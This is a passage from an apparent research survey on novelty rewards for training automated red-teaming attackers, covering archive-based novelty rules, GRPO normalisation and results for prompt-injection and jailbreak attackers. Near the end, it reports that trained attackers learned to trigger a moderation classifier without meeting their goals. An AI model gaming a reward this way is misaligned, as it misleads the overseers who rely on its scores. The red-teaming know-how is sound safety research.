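After $m$ copies of the outlier have been added to the archive, its mean novelty is $99/(99+m)$. Its nearest-neighbour novelty is zero after one copy, and its 16-neighbour novelty is $(16-m)/16$ until it reaches zero after 16 copies. The table shows these values alongside those for an archive that starts with 9,999 identical attacks. The nearest-neighbour figures are the same for both archives.

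| Copies of the outlier in the archive | Mean, 99 old entries | Mean, 9,999 old entries | 16 neighbours | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.9996 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.9984 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.9975 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.9902 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 |

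The effect on training depends on how these numbers compare with the reward for trying something else. Suppose the attacker could also write a new kind of attack with a similarity of 0.2 to everything in the archive, which gives it a novelty of 0.8 under every rule. With the nearest-neighbour rule, one copy of the outlier is enough to make the new kind more rewarding. With 16 neighbours, it takes four copies. With the mean, it takes 25 copies in the small archive and 2,500 in the large one. If the archive held 256,000 entries, the halfway point of a DiveR-CT run, the mean would require 64,000 copies, or 250 full batches.

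All the rules eventually rank the new kind above the outlier, but under the mean the change is so slow that a training run may end before this happens.

An attack's mean distance from the archive can also rise. The original 99 attacks start with a novelty of 0, which rises to $m/(99+m)$ once the archive holds $m$ copies of the outlier. After 99 copies, both attacks have a novelty of 0.5, and the attacker could alternate between them from then on. With ten attacks at right angles to one another, writing each equally often would keep the novelty of all ten at 0.9 indefinitely. Nearest-neighbour novelty cannot recover unless the designer removes entries, because a new entry can reduce an attack's distance to its nearest neighbours but never increase it.

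### Why novelty falls even without repetition

Under a nearest-neighbour rule, rewards fall even if the attacker never repeats itself, because the space around each attack fills up. Ten points scattered along a one-metre line are typically about 10 centimetres apart, and 100 points about one centimetre. On a square metre, the same increase shrinks the typical gap only about threefold, because the points spread across two dimensions.

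The general rule follows from counting. In a region with $d$ dimensions, a small ball of radius $r$ takes up a share of the region proportional to $r^d$. If $n$ attacks fill the region evenly, the ball contains about $n\,c\,r^d$ of them, where $c$ is a constant. The $k$-th nearest neighbour lies roughly where that count reaches $k$:

$$n\,c\,r^d \approx k \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r \approx \Big(\frac{k}{c\,n}\Big)^{1/d} \propto n^{-1/d}$$

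*Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds* (Percus and Martin, 1998) derives the exact average distance to the $k$th-nearest neighbour for points scattered at random over a flat space without edges. In the formula, $k$ and $n$ appear in separate factors, so the distance to the sixteenth neighbour shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the first. The space of embeddings may be curved, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) covers such cases with a looser condition, that the volume of a ball of radius $r$ must stay between two fixed multiples of $r^d$. The same rate then holds even if the attacks are spread unevenly, provided no part of the region is almost empty.

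Cosine distance shrinks faster than Euclidean distance. For two embeddings of length 1 that lie $r$ apart, $1 - \cos\theta = r^2/2$, so cosine distance falls as $n^{-2/d}$ while $r$ falls as $n^{-1/d}$.

The relevant $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings, which measures how many directions they vary in. It can be smaller than the number of entries in the embedding vector because texts occupy only part of the available space. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated it for 10,000 Wikipedia passages by comparing each passage's distances from its two nearest neighbours. Some of the embedding models they tested produce vectors with 4,096 entries, but the intrinsic dimensions ranged from about 11 to 81, depending on the model and the task described in its prompt. The next table applies the $n^{-2/d}$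 rule to values in that range. Growth by a factor of 2,000 corresponds to the archive's growth from the first batch of a DiveR-CT run to the last.

| Intrinsic dimension | Cosine distance left after tenfold growth | Left after 2,000-fold growth | Growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66% | 25% | 45 times |
| 20 | 79% | 47% | about 1,000 times |
| 40 | 89% | 68% | about 1 million times |
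| 81 | 94% | 83% | about 1.6 trillion times |

These figures are only a rough guide to red teaming. Tsukagoshi and Sasano did not test the embedding model used in DiveR-CT. Attacks from a single attacker are also probably less varied than Wikipedia text, which would lower the dimension and make the reward shrink faster.

As the archive fills a region evenly, the novelty of every attack there falls by the same percentage, so the differences between those attacks shrink too. For example, novelties of 0.4 and 0.2 might fall to 0.2 and 0.1. An attack far outside the region keeps its full novelty, so its advantage over the familiar attacks grows. This helps exploration, but it also favors strange texts that do not work as attacks.

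Zheng and colleagues reward $\ln \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, so if every distance in a region halves, every reward there falls by 0.69 and the differences between attacks stay the same. Their full density formula also contains $\ln n$, which rises as the archive grows and would offset this fall. They leave it out of the reward, which does not affect the ranking because $n$ is the same for all attacks scored at one time.

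Similarly, the word-overlap reward for ordinary phrasing falls as the archive grows, because more word sequences have already occurred in it. Comparing against only a sample of the archive can reverse this. To save time, Zheng and colleagues sampled at most three batches, or 768 entries with their default settings. Early in training, that sample includes the whole archive, but by the end of a 50,000-attack run, an attack stored only once has about a 1.5% chance of being in it. The reward for copying a rare old attack therefore rises during training, although an attack with thousands of copies would still appear in nearly every sample.

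### Testing the number of neighbours

The choice of $k$ did not make a large difference in the DiveR-CT training runs, even though the rules differ widely in the cluster example. The runs used 1 neighbour, 16 neighbours and the whole archive, against an instruction-following version of GPT-2. The table gives the results with their standard errors, and higher numbers mean more variety in every row except the first.

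| Measure | 1 neighbour | 16 neighbours | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.682 ± 0.005 | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.003 |
| SelfBLEU diversity | 0.837 ± 0.015 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.792 ± 0.025 |
| Vendi score, wording | 0.899 ± 0.071 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.896 ± 0.055 |
| Vendi score, meaning | 0.113 ± 0.001 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 |
| Average distance | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.411 ± 0.012 |

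The Vendi score for meaning was only 0.006 higher with 16 neighbours than with the whole archive, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.015. No difference between two columns is as large as twice its standard error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 16 neighbours work best overall, but three runs per setting are too few to establish this.

Using 1 or 16 neighbours gives similar results partly because, in a filled region with 20 dimensions, Percus and Martin's formula puts the sixteenth neighbour only about 18% farther away than the first. The two rules differ mainly for attacks that the archive contains a few times, and it soon contains more than 16 copies of any attack that the attacker strongly favours.

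The success rate fell when Zhao and colleagues added the 16-neighbour reward to curiosity-driven red teaming. They therefore compared the result with a mean-based run that had a similar success rate because it gave less weight to the judge's score. The table also includes the mean-based run with the original weight.

| Measure | Mean, judge weight 0.4 | 16 neighbours, judge weight 0.4 | Mean, judge weight 0.3 |
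|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.692 ± 0.028 | 0.481 ± 0.022 | 0.444 ± 0.055 |
| Vendi score, wording | 0.559 ± 0.149 | 0.848 ± 0.018 | 0.767 ± 0.113 |
| Vendi score, meaning | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.102 ± 0.003 | 0.083 ± 0.017 |
| Average distance | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.387 ± 0.003 | 0.355 ± 0.040 |

At equal weights, the Vendi score for meaning rose from 0.084 to 0.102, a gain of more than three standard errors, but the success rate fell by 21 percentage points. Compared with the run that had a similar success rate, the gain is almost as large but only about one standard error, because that run's results varied more. The lower success rate probably doesn't explain the gain, since the two mean-based runs have nearly the same Vendi score for meaning despite very different success rates.

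The fall in success may be an effect of the novelty reward's scale. If novelty varies more between attacks under the 16-neighbour rule than under the mean, the same weight of 1 gives novelty more influence relative to the judge's score. Changing $k$ would then change both which attacks count as novel and how much success the attacker will give up for novelty.

The word-overlap reward may also explain why the rules differ so little in practice. Every version tested kept this reward, which already penalises exact copies much as a nearest-neighbour rule would. In the cluster example, it would cut the reward for repeating the outlier after the first copy, even if the embedding reward used the mean. The tests therefore measure what nearest neighbours add to a system that already penalises repetition. They don't show how the mean would perform without the word-overlap reward.

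## What a changing reward does to the attacker's training

A novelty reward depends on both the attack and the archive, but in most designs the attacker never sees the archive, so it has to learn from rewards that change for reasons it cannot observe.

### A reward that depends on something hidden

In reinforcement learning, the state of a task is everything needed to predict the reward for each action. The usual convergence guarantees assume that the learner observes the state and that the rules stay the same. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that exploration bonuses break this assumption, because the record of past visits is part of the state but the learner does not see it. They compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. The best policy is to switch actions at every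 step, but a learner without a clock cannot follow it.

An attacker that sees only its instructions, and not the archive, does best by varying its attacks. Suppose ten attacks succeed, and each earns 1 point the first time and nothing afterwards. An attacker that sees the archive can collect all 10 points in ten attempts. Without the archive, the best fixed policy is to choose among the ten attacks at random with equal probability, which earns about 6.5 points on average because some attempts repeat earlier ones. An attacker that always writes the same attack earns 1 point.

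A fixed policy does not always fall this far behind. Under the mean rule, an attacker can keep its novelty high by dividing its output evenly among very different attacks. But a policy that is best today is not guaranteed to remain best as the archive grows.

Training gives the attacker an indirect memory, since past rewards have changed its weights. But this memory updates slowly, and it reflects what used to be novel as well as what is novel now.

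### Stale values and outdated scores

In actor-critic methods such as PPO, the critic predicts the score an attack should earn, and the attacker learns from the difference between the actual score and that prediction. When novelty keeps falling, the critic's predictions lag behind and are too high. If novelty falls by 0.02 per step and the critic closes a tenth of its error per step, the prediction settles at 0.2 above the true average. An attack that scores 0.1 better than average then gets an advantage of −0.1, so training makes it less likely.

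Some implementations remove this shared error by subtracting the batch's average advantage. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used such normalisation with PPO but not with A2C, another actor-critic method. Subtracting the average does not help when the error differs between instructions. If attacks on one subject have lost their novelty faster than the critic has learned, training makes attacks on that subject less likely, including the good ones.

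Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, describe a related problem in methods that learn a value for each action. The bonus for reaching a new area remains in the value estimate after the area has stopped being new, so the learner explores too much and may oscillate between neighbouring states. They propose learning two values separately:

$$D(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a)$$

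Here $Q$ is the expected task reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $U$ is the expected exploration reward, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. The designer can change $\kappa$ during training without relearning $Q$ or $U$, or set it to zero to stop exploration.

For an attacker, this would mean one critic for the judge's score and another for novelty. With a fixed target, the first would learn a stable quantity. The second would still have to track a reward that changes as the archive grows, but its errors would no longer affect the estimate of success.

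Stored experience can also go out of date. Some algorithms keep old attempts in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave a deep Q-network (DQN), one of their learners, a buffer of a million steps. If an attacker's buffer stores an attack with its original novelty score of 0.8, the attacker keeps training on that score even after the attack's novelty has fallen to zero. A designer can avoid this by storing the judge's score and the text separately and recalculating novelty at each replay. PPO and GRPO discard each batch after a few updates, so their scores are never very old.

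### When every attack succeeds

GRPO has no critic that could become outdated as the reward changes, and it subtracts the group's mean reward, so a drop in novelty shared by the whole group cancels out. Its weakness is that it also divides by the group's standard deviation. When some attacks in a group fail, most of the spread in scores comes from the judge, but when they all succeed, it comes entirely from novelty, as the variance formula in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows for a similar reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can then turn small differences in novelty into large updates to the attacker.

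This is partly useful, since a group of equal scores would teach the attacker nothing. But the division also removes any information about how large the differences in novelty are. If each attack earns 1 for success plus $\lambda b_i$ for novelty, its advantage is

$$\frac{(1+\lambda b_i)-(1+\lambda \bar b)}{\lambda\,\sigma_b} = \frac{b_i-\bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

The weight $\lambda$ has disappeared, so cutting it from 1 to 0.01 does not change the advantages in these groups. A group split evenly between novelties of 0.49 and 0.51 also produces the same advantages as one split evenly between 0 and 1.

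A difference of 0.02 in novelty may only reflect a quirk of the embedding model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the reward's standard deviation falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the bound rises a hundredfold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary user requests and rewarded each reply with its quality score multiplied by the share of other replies in its group that differed in meaning. With the division, the trained model averaged 3.35 distinct replies per request on a novelty benchmark. Without it, the model averaged 5.49, slightly more than the 5.28 before training. Quality improved on one benchmark and was about the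 same on another. In mathematics, where the quality score was exactly 0 or 1, the division made little difference. These experiments had no archive, but novelty rewards based on embeddings are continuous and noisy, like the quality score for ordinary requests.

Beutel and colleagues keep the division and add a constant of 0.1 to the standard deviation. They apply it to the novelty scores of a whole batch before combining them with other rewards, and then pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

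$$R_{\text{Div}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5x}}, \qquad x = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b + 0.1}$$

The next table shows what happens to two attacks, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below it.

| Standard deviation of novelty | $x$ without the constant | $x$ with the constant | Rewards without the constant | Rewards with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±1 | ±0.09 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
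| 0.10 | ±1 | ±0.50 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.92 and 0.08 |
| 0.30 | ±1 | ±0.75 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

For a difference of 0.02 in novelty, the constant reduces the difference in reward from 0.99 to 0.22, which is still eleven times the difference in novelty. Standard GRPO implementations also add a constant, but *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small number for numerical stability. A value of one millionth prevents division by zero and has almost no effect at a standard deviation of 0.01.

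The constant also determines how drift in scale affects training. As the archive grows and novelty scores move closer together, novelty loses influence if the constant is large. Without a constant, novelty has as much influence at the end of the run as at the start, even if the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise.

### Changing the normalisation

Designers can also drop the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO on pass-or-fail rewards with DAPO, another popular variant of GRPO, which changes which groups contribute to training. If a red-teaming system discarded every group in which all attacks succeed, it would lose the groups in which novelty has the most influence.

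In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately and then add the results. They show that normalising the sum instead loses information. In a group of two answers with two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. With separate normalisation, the second pair gets −1.41 and 1.41. When they trained a model to use software tools, normalising the sum without dividing by the standard deviation improved correctness as much as separate normalisation did, but the model failed to learn the required format.

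For a novelty reward, however, separate normalisation can magnify small differences even more. Suppose a group of 16 attacks has eight successes and eight failures, each with four attacks at a novelty of 0.41 and four at 0.39. If GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards, this difference in novelty changes the advantage by 0.04, while success changes it by 2. If GRPO normalises the rewards separately, each changes the advantage by 2, so a trivial difference in novelty counts as much as success.

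*PIPETTE* normalises its rewards separately but partly avoids this problem. Failed attacks get no reward for using a new strategy, so in a group with both successful and failed attacks, the zeros account for much of the spread in that reward. A language model also grades how fully known strategies explain an attack on a five-point scale, which leaves fewer tiny differences for normalisation to magnify.

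Subtracting the group's average can cause trouble too, if the system measures novelty within the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show why. An unusual attack raises its own novelty, but it also raises the novelty of the attacks it differs from, and therefore the average that GRPO subtracts. In a group of two, both attacks have the same distance from each other, so the novelty reward cancels completely. For an average of pairwise distances in a group of $K$, the share of the intended weight that survives is

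$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

This fraction is a third for groups of four and 47% for groups of 16, and it never reaches half. Multiplying the novelty weight by the inverse of the fraction corrects the loss if the distances are symmetric and $K$ is greater than 2. Gao and colleagues also propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. In a test with two answers per question, they trained a model to match the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. GRPO raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

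An archive that contains only earlier batches avoids this problem, because an unusual attack does not change the scores of the others in its group. However, duplicates within a group all count as novel.

### The policy lags behind the archive

Even with accurate scores, the novelty reward may disappear before the attacker has time to respond to it. Suppose attacks A and B always succeed. The archive is full of copies of A and has none of B, so B has a novelty of 0.8. The attacker writes B only 5% of the time. As in the earlier example of two equally good attacks, each group has 20 attacks, and each copy of an attack changes that attack's logit by 0.05 times the copy's advantage. The system scores each group against the archive, then adds the group to the archive. The table gives expected values.

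| Novelty rule | B's share, with division by the standard deviation | B's share, without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 7.5% when B's novelty runs out | 5.4% when B's novelty runs out |
| 16 nearest neighbours | 61% when B's novelty runs out | 9% when B's novelty runs out |
| Mean over 10,000 old entries | 97% after 10 rounds, and rising | 97% after about 40 rounds, and rising |

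The nearest-neighbour rule stops rewarding B after one round, before the attacker has learned to write it often. The mean rule keeps rewarding B even after the attacker has almost abandoned A. With 16 neighbours, the outcome depends on the normalisation. Normalisation divides out the size of the novelty reward, so B gets the same push at a novelty of 0.3 as at 0.8. Once B's novelty has run out, both attacks earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the share of each attack stops changing.

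Updating the archive less often gives the attacker more time to adapt to the current reward. If the system kept the archive unchanged for five rounds, the nearest-neighbour rule with the division would also raise B's share to 61%. After ten rounds, B's share would be 97%, so waiting too long replaces one repeated attack with another.

When *PIPETTE* updates its dictionary of strategies, it keeps the earlier records and adds only new attacks that the old dictionary explained poorly. If it built each new dictionary from the latest attacks alone, the attacker could return to old strategies and earn the reward again.

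Capping the bonus also limits the effect of its changes. Dai and colleagues, who trained models on mathematics, capped it at a fixed fraction of the task reward and reduced the bonus's weight during training. Under this cap, an attacker that scores 0 for success would get no bonus.

Papers usually report only final results, so it is hard to tell how often these problems disrupt real red-teaming runs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes experiments with an added diversity reward. In some cases, the reward produced attackers with more varied attacks and a higher success rate on unfamiliar tests. It also made learning less stable, and some runs collapsed, producing very poor attackers. This instability fits the problems described here, though a badly chosen weight on that reward could also have caused it.

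### Showing the learner its history

Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, called Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE). If the reward depends on a hidden record, the designer can show that record to the learner. The learner only needs the sufficient statistics, meaning a summary that contains everything required to calculate the bonus. If $o_t$ is what the learner normally observes and $\phi_t$ is the summary, the new state is

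$$\hat s_t = (o_t, \phi_t)$$

If the state includes a summary of the history that determines the bonus, the bonus is a fixed function of the state and the action. Suppose a learner in a maze earns $1/\sqrt{N}$ for entering a square, where $N$ is the number of visits including the current one. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, so the reward appears to change if the learner sees only the maze. If it also sees the visit counts, the reward for entering that square with those counts is always the same. The learner must also be able to update the summary from the latest step alone, as it can with visit counts.

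They tested three kinds of bonus. The count-based bonus was summarized by a table of visits. E3B, which estimates novelty from embeddings, was summarized by a matrix of up to 512 by 512 numbers describing the embeddings seen so far. The third bonus rewarded states that were surprising under a bell-curve model of past states, and its summary was the model's mean and variance.

The test environments were three mazes of 32 by 32 squares, a large 3D game map, a grid task called DeepSea, two sets of computer-generated mazes (MiniHack and Procgen), and 3D scans of apartments. Most tests compared a learner that had the summary with one that had the same bonus but no summary. Some also included learners with no bonus or with other exploration methods.

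Learners given the summary generally covered more of the mazes and the 3D map. In one maze, reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions. Learners without a bonus never found it, and PPO and A2C came close to the best possible score only when given the visit counts. The same was true of PPO with a recurrent memory, which could in principle have learned to count visits itself. In the Procgen mazes, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. These results come from six runs per setting.

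In DeepSea, the learner moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the bottom right corner and loses a small amount for each move to the right. The baseline was DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploring and for collecting the task reward. The table gives average scores and standard deviations for grids of increasing size.

| Method | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
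|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL with A2C | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.23 | 0.42 ± 0.16 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.08 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 ± 0.20 | 0.92 ± 0.18 | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.27 | −0.01 ± 0.01 |
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.95 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 ± 0.19 | 0.45 ± 0.31 | 0.11 ± 0.25 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.09 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 ± 0.29 | 0.67 ± 0.33 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.23 |
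| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 ± 0.29 | 0.78 ± 0.21 | 0.70 ± 0.28 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.42 ± 0.33 |

SOFE scores highest on the three largest grids, but only with DQN, and its lead over the best DeRL result on the size-24 grid is just 0.02. With A2C, it scores lower than DeRL on four of the five grids. The standard deviations are also large.

The maze results are stronger evidence that the summary helps, but they do not show that it helps by making the reward stationary. Learners can also use the visit counts to find unexplored places. When the researchers edited the counts so that only one square appeared unvisited, trained learners headed straight for it. Knowing where to explore could help even if the reward were easy to learn without the counts.

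A later study suggests that a bonus does little for a learner that cannot remember what it finds. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, combined two exploration bonuses with six network designs. The learners did not see the record that the bonus kept. In one task, they had to discover an invisible path and remember it after each mistake. With the E3B bonus, the success rate of one recent memory design rose from 17% to 63%, while that of an older design rose only from 14% to 18%. The success rate of a network without memory fell from 6% to zero. However, the task required memory, so these results do not isolate the effect of a changing reward.

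An attacker would need a summary of its archive, and the size of that summary depends on the novelty rule. Under the mean rule, the attacker can calculate the embedding reward from the archive's mean embedding, and can keep that mean up to date if it also has the number of entries. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, it needs every distinct entry. A table of counts for different kinds of text would be more compact, but Dai and colleagues found that this worked poorly for mathematical reasoning. When they sorted solutions into cells by their embeddings, most fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones.

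### Letting the attacker see its earlier attempts

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, give the attacker its history as text. For each goal, the attacker makes several attempts in one conversation. After each attempt, they tell the attacker whether it succeeded and, if it was too similar to earlier ones, they say so. They then ask for a different attack. The attacker therefore sees the attempts that determine its next novelty reward.

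The reward depends on the most similar earlier attempt:

$$b_T = 1 - \max_{t<T}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one, sim is cosine similarity, and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is an embedding with the goal removed. All attempts in a conversation share a goal, so their ordinary embeddings would be similar even if their styles differed.

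To remove the goal, the researchers take the embeddings of the example attacks for all goals in the batch. A standard matrix method, QR decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions $Q$ that covers these embeddings. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

$$P = Q(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top, \qquad \phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

In a three-dimensional example, the first direction represents the goal, and two attacks have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64, all of it from the shared goal. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), whose similarity is zero. In practice, the separation is imperfect because the method also removes part of the example attacks' style.

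The attacker gets no credit at one step for rewards at later steps. If its first attempt uses the most effective style, later attempts have to avoid that style, but the first attempt is not penalized for this. This rules out planning, but training also does not have to estimate future novelty.

The reward is still not completely stationary. The goals in the batch determine which directions count as style, and the normalisation compares each attempt with the rest of the batch, so the same degree of variety earns less as the attacker becomes more varied overall.

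The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with five attempts per goal, and tested them with ten attempts on new goals. Another reward kept the first attempt close to an example attack, and the full reward was the product of all the parts, including a length penalty. The single-step attacker had no novelty reward. The tables report averages over the ten attempts, and the ± figures show the spread across three trained attackers. The researchers measured diversity across all attacks at the same step, so this measure also reflects variety between conversations.

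The first task was prompt injection.

| Method | Attack diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single-step training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Multi-step training | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step training, style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Multi-step training did not increase overall diversity here. The style projection raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, but the spread of the results was about as large as the gain.

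The second task was jailbreaking, or getting a model to give unsafe replies. Beutel and colleagues included plain reinforcement learning and their own version of curiosity-driven red teaming, with its ten-batch archive.

| Method | Attack diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
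| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Single-step training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step training | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step training, style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

The gain in style diversity, from 0.31 to 0.48, is clearer in this task. But these success rates count any reply that a content-moderation classifier flagged as unsafe. When the judge assessed whether replies met the specific goal, the success rate was 15% for single-step training and only 3% for multi-step training. The attackers had largely learned to trigger the classifier without meeting the goal. The curiosity-driven attacker's success rate on the judge's measure was 1%, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their diversity scores.

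The curiosity-driven attacker was also at a disadvantage in this test. Its reward had depended on an archive it never saw, and its training did not teach it to use earlier attempts in a conversation. Its success rate was high on the first attempt and then dropped. The multi-step attackers had practised responding to a visible history, and their attacks kept getting more varied up to the tenth attempt, although they had trained with only five.

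Starting each conversation with an empty history lets the attacker meet short histories thousands of times, so it can learn a general rule for what to try next. A lifelong archive passes through each stage of growth only once, so even an attacker that could see it would always face an archive larger than any it had trained on. The archive would also soon be too long to include in the prompt. Its advantage is that it penalises repetition across conversations as well as within them.

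## How exploration collapses despite the novelty reward

Exploration collapses when the attacker stops finding new modes, which are groups of attacks that succeed in the same way. A novelty reward is supposed to prevent this, but it can stay high while the attacker finds nothing useful. An attacker that writes different nonsense every time is always novel, even though it never succeeds. Another may keep rewording one working attack and still produce text whose embeddings differ enough to count as varied.

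### Giving up on success

The simplest way to combine success and novelty is to add them. Suppose an attacker's reward is its success rate plus its novelty, each with a weight of 1. The attacker can write one kind of attack that succeeds 90% of the time, or random strings of words that never succeed but always differ from everything in the archive.

| | Success | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
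| Successful attack, at first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Successful attack, after many uses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Failing text | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the rewards are added, the successful attack at first scores clearly higher than failing text. The two score the same once the attack's novelty has fallen to 0.1, and below that, failing text scores higher. The attacker then writes fewer successful attacks, so it has fewer examples from which to relearn them.

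More generally, an attack with success rate $s$ earns less reward than completely novel text that fails once the attack's novelty drops below $1 - s/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the novelty weight. Cutting the weight to 0.5 would solve the problem in this example, since no loss of novelty could then outweigh a success rate of 0.9. But the same weight may not suit a well-defended target. If the best attack there works only 20% of the time, completely novel failing text earns more once that attack's novelty falls below 0.6.

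Multiplying the two scores avoids the tie, because text that never succeeds gets no reward, however novel it is. Beutel and colleagues multiply their main rewards because they found this the most effective way to stop the attacker from neglecting one of them. In their jailbreaking task, however, they average two measures of success: whether the reply meets the specific goal and whether a moderation classifier flags it. An attacker can therefore get half the points for a flagged reply that doesn't meet the goal, and the trained attackers mostly produced such replies. They mention multiplying these two measures as an alternative.

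Multiplication has its own weaknesses. If every early attack on a difficult target fails, every product is zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from, whereas a sum would still reward it for trying something different. Beutel and colleagues also found that training suffers when any factor gets too close to zero. The protection also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistakenly gives the random strings a score of 0.1, their product is 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 for the attack that works.

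### Making success a threshold

Zhao and colleagues take a different approach in DiveR-CT. They argue that a red team has little reason to prefer an attack with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, especially as the classifier is imperfect. Their attacker therefore maximises novelty on condition that its average toxicity score reaches a chosen threshold and its text stays readable. In simplified notation, the objective is

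$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda_S,\,\lambda_G \ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[N + \lambda_S\,(S - \tau) + \lambda_G\,(g - G)\big]$$

$N$ stands for the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. $S$ is the judge's toxicity score and $\tau$ is the average score required, while $G$ is a gibberish score and $g$ is its limit. The weights $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_G$ are Lagrange multipliers that training adjusts automatically. $\lambda_S$ rises when the average toxicity score is below $\tau$, which makes success count for more, and falls when the average is above $\tau$, which makes novelty count for more.

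The weight changes gradually. If it is 1, the threshold is 0.7 and a batch averages 0.5, the weight rises by about 4% (ignoring momentum, which carries over part of earlier adjustments). Its maximum is 10. In the additive example, the exhausted attack and the failing text tie at a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, the attack earns 1.9 and the failing text still earns 1.0.

The threshold applies to the average, so individual attacks can still fail. In the example, the attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 by writing the successful attack 78% of the time and failing text the rest of the time. This mixture is hard to keep steady, because the attacker does best by writing only the attack when the weight is slightly above 1 and only the failing text when it is slightly below. This may be why the toxicity scores in DiveR-CT rose and fell in waves, with the weight lagging slightly behind. Zhao and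 colleagues suspect that the waves help. While the score is below the threshold, the attacker can move away from its usual attacks, and it may then find different ones when success starts to matter more again.

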